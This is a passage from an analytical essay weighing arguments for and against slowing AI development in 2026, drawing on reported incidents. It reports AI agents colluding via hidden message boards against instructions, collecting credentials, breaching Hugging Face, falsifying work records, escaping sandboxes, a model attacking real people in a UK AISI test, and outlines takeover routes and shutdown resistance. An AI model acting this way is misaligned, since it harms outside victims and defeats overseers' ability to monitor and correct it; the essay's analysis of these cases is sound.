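3. Staying switched on also helps, because an agent that is off cuts no costs. So does keeping the same goal, because an agent with a new goal would stop working on the old one.
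4. A capable agent will therefore tend to choose these means, unless its goal or its training rules them out.
5. Managers who want to switch it off or change its goal are now in its way.

None of these steps involves a drive. Philosophers call cutting costs the agent's *final* goal, and access or survival its *instrumental* goals, which it pursues only because they serve the final one. Swoboda and colleagues add that this threatens humanity only if people have specified the final goal badly, which is easy to do, and the system has become so much more capable than people that they can't correct the mistake.

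Sceptics reasonably object that step 1 assumes a machine that holds on to a goal over time and plans towards it. A language model that answers a question and then stops is not obviously such a machine. Developers could also limit an agent's goal by telling it to finish a task by six o'clock with certain tools and then stop. Such an agent would gain very little from still being switched on at seven. Instrumental convergence by itself does not predict which machines people will build.

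By 2026, however, companies were building agents that pursue a goal for days. The July agents had a limited goal, to pass one test, and explicit limits on how to pass it. OpenAI found that they rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they reasoned. Some stopped thinking about their own task and began collecting access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This is very close to what step 2 predicts.

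Other actions by the agents fit the theory less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, which makes no sense for an agent that cares only about its own score. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training its models to work in teams. A few agents refused to join the attack, and one of them wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." After Hugging Face revoked the group's access, one agent considered creating a new credential, found it couldn't, and waited.

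An AI can evidently seek access and resources without having a drive to do so. It is much less clear how far one would go. Some outside process seems to have ended many of the runs at once on 12 July, so nobody learned whether those agents would have resisted a shutdown. The investigation's terms also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

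### "Safety is ordinary engineering"

In Seoul LeCun said that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Huang also regards AI safety as mainly an engineering problem, and Hong reports that he wants AI companies to put their engineers to work on safety and verification. Their argument is an analogy:

1. Engineers have made other dangerous machines, such as jet aircraft, very safe.
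2. AI is a machine like these in the ways that matter for safety.
3. Therefore engineers can make AI safe by the same methods.

In aviation, those methods are specific. Before a new type of jet engine carries passengers, its maker runs it on a test stand, throws water and birds into it, and shows that the casing holds if a blade breaks off. A public authority then has to certify the design. If an aircraft crashes anyway, investigators independent of the airline and the manufacturer look for the cause and publish what they find, and other manufacturers learn from it.

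AI companies test their products too, but an AI system may be able to interfere with the measurements, unlike an engine on a test stand. In the transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own work, and about 7% had falsified entries in it. The falsifications the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

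Researchers have begun to document failures of AI agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) describes a report METR published in May 2026 on AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of confidential information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from sandboxes, inventing results or hiding what they had done.

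Investigations in AI are still much weaker than in aviation. To its credit, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in and did not pay them. But it set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators state that, apart from exceptions they mark, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, which is like an air-accident inquiry leaving out how the manufacturer built the engine and why the alarm failed.

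American law has no equivalent of the aviation certificate for AI models. In September Amodei was still calling on governments to make leading AI companies accept outside evaluators. LeCun's comparison therefore depends heavily on its condition, "given proper safety standards". Someone who wants to slow AI down could agree with LeCun's whole sentence and add that the standards don't exist yet. Huang, by contrast, wants the engineering without new AI laws.

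Jordan prefers a comparison with chemical engineering, where, he says, nobody would have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. He means this as a criticism of OpenAI, and it is a fair one. But the comparison is a poor reason for calm, because chemical plants became safer when people took explosions seriously.

There is some good evidence that engineering can make models much safer. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI produced both results itself, with hindsight, but they suggest that existing protections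 would have prevented much of the damage if the company had applied them to the original ExploitGym run.

Swoboda and colleagues see a deeper difference between AI and most other technologies. Aviation became safe by learning from a long series of crashes, but people might get only one chance with a misaligned superintelligence. This objection holds only if smaller accidents don't teach people enough beforehand, and sceptics who expect gradual progress think they will.

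### "There will be time to intervene"

LeCun's argument in Seoul was that AI develops gradually, in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule over people. Swoboda and colleagues examine a more general version, which they call the checkpoints for intervention argument:

1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, AI development would have to pass several checkpoints.
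2. At each checkpoint people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions along the way.

The first checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this checkpoint is enough. His advice about an all-powerful "Doomsday Computer" is "don't build one". Later, people would have to give up control of the energy and chips the system runs on, automate the whole economy, or let it have weapons of mass destruction. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve people until then, because it would depend on them as people depend on plants for oxygen. The last checkpoint is the off switch. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling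 AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would be nearly useless because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into whatever it needed and leave copies of itself in many places. They have more hope for the first checkpoint, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system before they finish building it and then agree not to build it. They point out that no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

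What they say about the later checkpoints is true almost by definition, since a superintelligence is better than people at nearly everything, including getting past checkpoints. It doesn't answer LeCun, who denies that such a system could arrive without many weaker ones before it. If he is right, what matters is how well people deal with the weaker ones, and OpenAI's summer gives a rare chance to check:

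- In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network. They decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared service, OpenAI opened a security investigation. It rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing.
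- On 8 July the agents had a new message board.
- On 13 July Hugging Face locked the agents out, and three days later it announced the intrusion publicly.
- On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

The first premise holds here, since there were plenty of checkpoints. The second holds only in a weak sense, because people could have intervened but did not understand what they were looking at. The managers who handled the July investigation did not know that the message board existed or what it meant. As far as the investigators could tell, these agents were hardly trying to hide from people, and the danger would be harder to recognise if they had been.

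OpenAI did intervene forcefully afterwards by pausing one kind of training for its newest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. No laboratory had done anything like this in response to the 2023 letter. On 28 August, though, OpenAI began training its next, more powerful model.

"Gradual" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that AI improves in small steps or that it improves slowly. Only slow improvement gives people time to respond. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has begun, every step could be small and there could still be only a few months between a system that embarrasses its makers and one they can't stop.

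### "The incidents show human carelessness"

LeCun has the simplest explanation of what happened in July. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said in an interview with Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and said that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible. Jordan told Cerf that OpenAI had been running "rather stupid experiments" in which it let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. As an argument:

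1. The incidents happened because people designed and supervised the tests badly.
2. People can design and supervise tests well.
3. Therefore the incidents are not evidence that AI itself is dangerous.

OpenAI would largely accept the first premise. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and has admitted missing early signals and leaving its best monitoring switched off. Forlini adds that an OpenAI safety researcher had named the laboratories' weak cybersecurity as a main reason AI might do great harm. LeCun and that researcher agree about the fault but not about how much to worry.

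LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked is harder to defend. The instructions allowed only one method, and the agents discussed this restriction at length while trying to get round it. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that the user had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face and that it should not cause unauthorised harm. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one took this as permission and carried on.

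LeCun's remark is better read with "asking" taken to include training, in which developers reward some behaviour and not other behaviour. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that the training had reinforced it. So the agents were doing what their makers had taught them to do. But this is also what safety researchers mean by misalignment, because the agents learned something other than what their developers intended. Up to this point, LeCun and Amodei are describing the same facts, which LeCun calls bad design and Amodei calls misalignment.

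They disagree about what will happen as the agents improve. LeCun considers such incidents "totally preventable". Cotra told Axios that focusing on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they still have the same motivations, will try as hard as they can to find holes. Amodei shares this fear and notes that other companies, including his own, have had milder incidents. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot", and Cotra wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one people get.

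LeCun's remedy also has to work outside the large laboratories. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) notes that many people think open-weight models are only three to six months behind the models that carried out the attack. If that is right, anyone will soon be able to run a comparable model, and some people will run one in a worse sandbox than OpenAI's or with no sandbox at all.

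#### The argument from human frailty

Swoboda and colleagues analyse a more ambitious relative of LeCun's argument, which they call the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean the ordinary limits of people and organisations, such as ignorance, recklessness, overconfidence and weak regulation. In shortened form:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. Therefore people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
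3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. Therefore they need not spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

They accept that many serious risks would shrink if people were more careful. They object mainly to the last step, because people may have to study the scenarios they are supposed to ignore under the argument in order to know which weaknesses matter. The July incident, which happened after they wrote, is a good example. The serious mistake was failing to see why messages between agents were important, and someone who had thought about how agents might work together against instructions would have been more likely to see it.

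They also suspect that the first premise is empty. Almost any accident with any technology can be traced to somebody's decision, so a defender can always find some frailty to blame, and the premise then doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Some frailties may also be impossible to fix. Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely about AI that at least one of these leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, which gives little reason to trust people to manage the risk by being sensible.

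#### The British incident

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also had an accident that month. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. The institute deliberately runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

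The institute had run this test 122 times with several models. It found that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two (institute findings quoted in Constellation Research, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, 2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly developed software project. The developer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, 2026).

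LeCun could fairly call this another leaky sandbox, since the institute had left the internet connected and is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls. But the uneven split between the models suggests that the setup was not the only cause. The split would be stronger evidence if the number of runs for each model were known.

The institute's follow-up report of October 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, gets closer to the cause. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when they asked about it separately. So the model had not simply mistaken a real person for part of an exercise, and it did not lack the knowledge that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic's own assessment called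 the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which supports the view that developers can train this behaviour away. They also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from models recognising a test. The replays alone can't show how much would carry over to real use.

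## What do builders say slowing down would cost?

Zuckerberg agrees that people must keep control of superintelligence, but he still opposes slowing down. Much of the industry's resistance is similar, in that it has more to do with the harm slowing down might do than with doubts about the danger of AI. To separate the two kinds of objection, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests an exercise in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. People who oppose restraint because extinction sounds far-fetched should imagine changing their minds about that, and then ask what they would think of restraint. Some of the drawbacks that builders name would then matter much less, though others, such as losing a race with China, would still matter a great deal.

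### Cures and growth that would come later

Andreessen made an especially harsh version of the argument from lost benefits in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called it "a form of murder" to let people die when AI could have saved them.

Some of the people who now want to slow down expect just as much from AI. Hassabis said on American television in 2025 that it might help cure all disease within about a decade. In the same essay that called for slower progress, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* also repeats his suggestion that AI could make economies grow by 10–20% a year, compared with the 2% or 3% that rich countries are used to. At 10% an economy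 doubles in about seven years, and at 20% in less than four.

If these forecasts are right, delay would do great harm. About 60 million people die each year, so if a technology could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean roughly six million more deaths. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that monitoring and "safety cases" (documented arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs, but that pacing will be "well worth this cost".

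Slowing AI development may delay new treatments less than it seems, because inventing a drug is only one of the slow steps. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and he expects AI to overload that process unless governments reform it. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, inventing the next ones a year later would delay treatment by less than a year. Faster approval would also save lives however fast AI develops. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models during a slowdown, though this would help little if the cures depend on models that nobody has built yet.

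If, as Andreessen argues, people who delay a cure are responsible for the deaths that follow, then people who release a dangerous system too early are responsible for the deaths it causes.

### The race with China

Hong reports that Trump posted in September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS." Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America "must win the global AI competition". Amodei is at least as worried about losing, and in June he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

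In January Amodei had called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies slowed down, he argued, authoritarian countries would simply keep going, and nobody had a way to enforce an agreement with them. He saw room only for "a slight moderation", which would work like this:

1. Advanced chips are the main bottleneck for powerful AI, and China is several years behind in making them in quantity.
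2. If democracies refuse to sell China chips and the machines that make them, Chinese AI will progress more slowly.
3. The democracies can then spend part of their lead on building AI more carefully, and still finish first.

With a two-year lead, for example, they could take an extra year and still be a year ahead. His September plan goes much further than a slight moderation, but it still relies on chip controls to protect the lead.

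Smugglers get chips past those controls, and each chip makes the lead a little shorter than planners in Washington think. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records senators of both parties questioning Huang about the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and about sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

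Huang and Amodei also draw opposite conclusions about trade from the same race. Huang wants the world's AI infrastructure to be built on American technology. Amodei has ridiculed that reasoning as a justification for selling chips to China, comparing it to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the casings.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It isn't clear which abilities a country has to lead in, by how much or for how long. It also isn't clear how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when factories, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. This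 question is awkward for people who fear both Chinese victory and loss of control, because the AI that would win the race outright is also the AI most likely to escape its owners' control.

China's government did not welcome Amodei's plan, which would deliberately slow China. Under the plan, Washington would withhold chips, crack down on smuggling and block China's remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

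Chinese officials have sometimes sounded like Western safety advocates when discussing control of AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence if the brakes don't work. In May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below agreed limits. These are only statements and promises, and both Chinese and American laboratories have kept releasing stronger models.

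#### Why beliefs about the other side matter

Much depends on what each government believes about the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose both score the possible outcomes as follows, where higher is better.

| Own choice | If the other country slows down | If the other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Racing alone scores less than slowing down together, because a country that wins alone may still lose control of what it has built. If the other country slows down with probability *p*, slowing down scores 4*p* on average and racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. So two governments that both want to slow down could end up racing just because each doubts that the other will slow down.

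Now suppose racing alone scores 5, because the winner takes everything and stays in control. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* whatever the other side does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Trump's post describes something like it. So a government's choice depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is and how far it trusts its rival, and evidence of danger could turn the second game into the first.

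Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned in July that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, Axios reports. Sharing information could help a little. Amodei praises the White House for steps towards a hotline on which the two countries would report AI incidents to each other. Each side could then learn that the other has had frightening accidents too, although a hotline can't prove that anyone has slowed down.

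### Is existing law enough?

Huang argued against any new laws or regulations in September, saying, "The market forces are already there." *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang urged people at the conference to run as fast as they could. He was more careful on CBS, where he said "not faster than we should". According to Huamani, Zuckerberg gave a fuller argument, writing that AI companies face "significant liability" for harm, so each already has a reason to train its models at a safe pace.

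Liability works for damage that a company can afford to pay for. A firm that expects to lose a $50 million lawsuit will spend $10 million to avoid it. But Amodei thinks a group of rogue agents could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and a company worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter limits on AI than Amodei does, makes roughly this argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), calling liability a vital tool that "cannot do the job on its own" because the incentives don't line up.

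Huang also told CBS that companies that call for regulation are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". On a New York Times podcast a few days later, he objected specifically to exemptions from antitrust law and product liability, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site iFeng. In the same interview, he said he would accept new rules for particular products, such as self-driving taxis, if existing rules left a gap.

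He is right that Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption so that laboratories could cooperate on safety. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to train models more slowly could look like such an agreement. Felstead (2026) had already warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Exemptions can be narrow, like the one federal officials used during the Covid pandemic to let competing suppliers of medical goods plan together. A broad exemption for AI would be more worrying, since companies allowed to discuss how fast they train models could easily end up discussing prices.

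There is much less evidence for the accusation about liability. Bessent has said that AI companies wanted relief from liability, but he did not name them. There has been at least one such proposal. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI, provided the developers publish certain information about it. Amodei takes the opposite position in his November outline. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he says that new regulation should not weaken liability, that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas.

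Huang also claimed, wrongly, that the companies are "not asking for more laws". Anthropic wants new laws as well as the antitrust exemption, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has called for mandatory national safety requirements.

### Power in few hands

Supporters of open-weight models fear that safety rules would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. The largest firms can easily afford tests, audits and resident evaluators, but smaller ones may not. If publishing a model's weights became illegal or legally risky, everyone else would have to rent AI from the largest firms, on those firms' terms. Huang told the Senate that open models are important to America's freedom to innovate and help researchers examine AI and make it safer. His company, Nvidia, had by then agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main place where people share such models, for $13 billion, so it has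 a large stake in them.

Some people who don't oppose slowing down share this worry. Nadella likes the idea of embedded evaluators but writes that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning. Musk suggests giving competitors a week or two to review each new model. He says they understand the technology better than officials do and have "an incentive to keep the others honest", but they would also have an incentive to delay a rival's product.

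Amodei shares some of this fear. He lists AI companies among those that might misuse AI to seize power, though he ranks them below the Chinese Communist Party. To protect small firms, his June proposal would require testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The legal publication Lawfare notes that he has long argued that regulation should spare small companies that are not at the frontier. This addresses the concern for start-ups, but not for a developer that wants to publish the weights of a very large model, which would be over the threshold.

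Amodei's proposed regulator could block the release of such a model, but it could not undo a release it had wrongly allowed, because nobody can recall weights once they are out.

A possible compromise is to delay publishing the weights. Axios reports that Altman has said development may need pacing so that society has time "to harden" against new abilities. For open models, this could mean letting software companies use a new model to find and fix their own security holes some months before everyone else gets the weights. A few months' delay would help less against biological weapons, because it would not change the problem Amodei points out, which is that disease agents spread by themselves, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised very quickly for huge numbers of people.

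### Fear as a harm

Huang thinks the warnings themselves do damage. "Scaring people is unnecessary," he told CBS, and he accused AI leaders of stirring up fear across America. Trump has blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). People who make this argument usually worry that young people will lose hope or give up on careers, that investors will hold back, and that the public will stop trusting the technology.

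An older alarm about jobs offers some evidence of how warnings affect young people. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Hospitals went on needing more radiologists. A 2019 survey of Canadian medical students by Bo Gong and colleagues found that worry about AI had discouraged some of them from choosing radiology. So a famous expert's mistaken warning can harm people. Comparable measurements for warnings of extinction are hard to find, and Huang offered none in his CBS interview. A proper test would compare people who had heard the warnings with similar people who had not, and track their anxiety and choices for a few years.

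The claim about investment doesn't fit the facts well. Anthropic has issued some of the loudest warnings, yet Amodei wrote in January that its valuation had grown more than sixfold during a year in which it argued publicly for regulation. Karpf notes that by September the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its models were also improving quickly, which could have attracted investment even if fear put some investors off, but evidently not many were deterred.

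Amodei rejects the view, popular in the industry, that public distrust of AI is a marketing problem. He thinks people are worried because they see real risks. But he also sees that public fear could lead to "formless anger and violence", and he thinks some of the backlash already has the wrong target, such as the water that data centres use. Whether Huang is right that frightening people is irresponsible depends on whether the danger is real.

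### What would the extra time be for?

Amodei says the question about a pause was always "What would you do with the extra time?" In 2023 he saw no good answer, because the models were too weak to be worth studying in that time. By 2026 researchers had plenty of faults to work on, in experiments like the UK AI Security Institute's replays and OpenAI's break-in tests. Nobody could have run these on a 2023 chatbot, because it couldn't carry out an attack. Amodei would use an extra year or two for this kind of work and for public debate about how society wants to use AI.

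Defenders of the 2023 letter can answer that it did specify how the pause should be used. It called for laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, and for developers to work with governments on stronger oversight. These requests are quite close to the first two steps of Amodei's own plan.

Some preparations don't need a powerful model. For example, a laboratory can protect its models from theft long before they are worth stealing. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, wrote in the October 2023 essay *We're not ready* that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving within a few years at more than 10%, and thought the necessary protections could not be ready by then. Information security alone might take years to build up.

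Governments could also have used the time. In June 2026 Amodei complained that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology, and a pause in 2023 might have given them that year. But he argues in the same essay that laws written so early would probably have aimed at the wrong things. He says Anthropic has seen this repeatedly with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are left out. This is a good argument against writing detailed rules early, but it doesn't apply to early work on security.

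There is also a case for pausing later, when researchers will have better models to study and better AI tools to study them with. But someone would have to recognise the right moment, which may be difficult, given that OpenAI's staff missed several warnings in a single summer.

Opponents of any slowdown say that safety research and capabilities research are nearly the same work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so halting capabilities research would also halt safety research. They add that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people who worried about alignment had nothing like a general AI system to study and produced mostly theory and toy experiments. Opponents see that period as a kind of pause that achieved little.

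This is a strong objection to stopping all AI research, but a weaker one to Amodei's proposal, under which companies would keep training models and researchers would keep access to them. The history arguably supports him, because it suggests that time is more useful once there is something to study. Another objection to any temporary limit is that companies could keep buying chips while it lasted, then make a sudden leap when it ended. Raising the limit in small steps would avoid some of this.

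Critics doubt that an extra year or two would be enough. Karnofsky wrote that even decades might not be, because the protections could require scientific breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. Mowshowitz considers even the safety standards that Anthropic hopes its rivals will copy "woefully inadequate". Each extra month should make models somewhat safer if alignment improves through steady testing and repair, as aircraft did, but a year could easily pass without progress if it needs a discovery that nobody has made yet.

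## Does self-interest explain the dismissals, or the warnings?

Each side accuses the other of being motivated by money. Huang told CBS that the people who predict catastrophe must have "ulterior reasons", although Hong quotes him as adding, "I don't know what their motives are." Huang's critics reply that he sells the chips AI runs on. Both accusations could be true whether AI turns out to be safe or dangerous.

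### What a motive can show

Suppose an estate agent who earns a commission tells a buyer that a roof is sound. The agent might say so even if the roof leaked, but the roof may still be sound. Rejecting a claim because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The buyer should still trust the agent's word less than a surveyor's.

How much less the agent's approval should count depends on how often each of them would approve a bad roof. Suppose one roof in five leaks, the surveyor approves 90% of sound roofs and 10% of leaking ones, and the agent approves every sound roof and 90% of leaking ones. After the surveyor's approval, the chance of a leak falls from 20% to about 3%, but after the agent's it falls only to about 18%. If the agent admits that the roof leaks, though, the buyer should believe it, because agents don't normally invent faults in what they are selling.

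Musk reasons about AI in this last way. When so many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, he said in September, "I think we should believe them" (quoted in Legum (2026), *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). His reasoning works only if such warnings go against the companies' interests, and people who suspect hype or regulatory capture think the warnings serve those interests.

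Motives matter only when the evidence for a claim is someone's word. Huang's "0% chance" and Hubinger's 10% are both personal judgments, so it is fair to ask what each man stands to gain. Motives are not relevant to the UK AI Security Institute's replays of its July incident, because another laboratory could repeat them.

### Who gains from calm?

Nvidia sells more chips if AI grows quickly, Meta wants fewer limits on releasing models, and LeCun's company is a bet that today's language models are a dead end.

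There is little direct evidence that such interests shaped what anyone said. Some comes from *Genius Makers*, a 2021 book by the journalist Cade Metz, which describes how Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings about AI. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with their push into AI. He therefore had a business reason to want less alarm, though he may also have thought the alarm was mistaken.

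#### Political spending

Since August 2025, people on both sides have put large sums into American elections, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leaders had given more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups by September.

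The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its committees have raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. These figures probably leave out a lot of money. In April the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and one affiliate does not have to disclose its donors.

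The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic is its main backer. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million himself and that Anthropic forbids the nonprofit to spend the company's money on elections. This restriction may make little difference, because if the nonprofit pays its other bills with Anthropic's money, it has more left for campaigns. Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that critics think Public First's policies would benefit Anthropic's business.

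| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national law | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spent on races for Congress | $37.6 million | $20.8 million by July 2026 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's race | More than $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). If this total is comparable with the $37.6 million, Public First and any smaller groups spent about $41 million. In that case, the side that wants more regulation spent at least as much on candidates as the side that wants less, which is unusual for an industry.

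The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most powerful models. Leading the Future supported the version the governor signed, but opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter one. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

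After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina, who also lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that most of the money the AI and cryptocurrency industries together spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. Meta held back even more. The Brennan Center reported that in 2025 Meta had pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two political groups. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, listed two Meta committees with $65 million between them as dormant in June 2026.

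Political donations are good evidence of which laws a donor wants, but weaker evidence of what the donor believes about extinction. Somebody could fear superintelligence and still prefer one national law to fifty state ones. But this defence is unconvincing for Brockman, OpenAI's president. He and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million in September 2025, and in November 2026 he joined Altman in proposing a ceiling on AI's abilities. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that, between those two events, OpenAI employees pressured him over the donations. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), he then told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction".

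### Looking away without being paid to

Many researchers who dismissed the danger had no large fortune at stake. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 essay for New Scientist, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger blames the dismissals mainly on the field's history and culture. Before 2012 he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry about it, an assumption he had dropped after ten years among them.

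In Krueger's account, several waves of hype had ended in disappointment by 2012, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower problems, such as self-driving cars. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers saw them as ignorant people worrying about science fiction. Krueger found that the researchers often didn't know the arguments they were dismissing. He also points out that the worry is easy to dismiss because no safe experiment can show for certain whether a system would kill everyone. Huang's complaint that existential fears are "not grounded on science" is a recent example of this dismissal.

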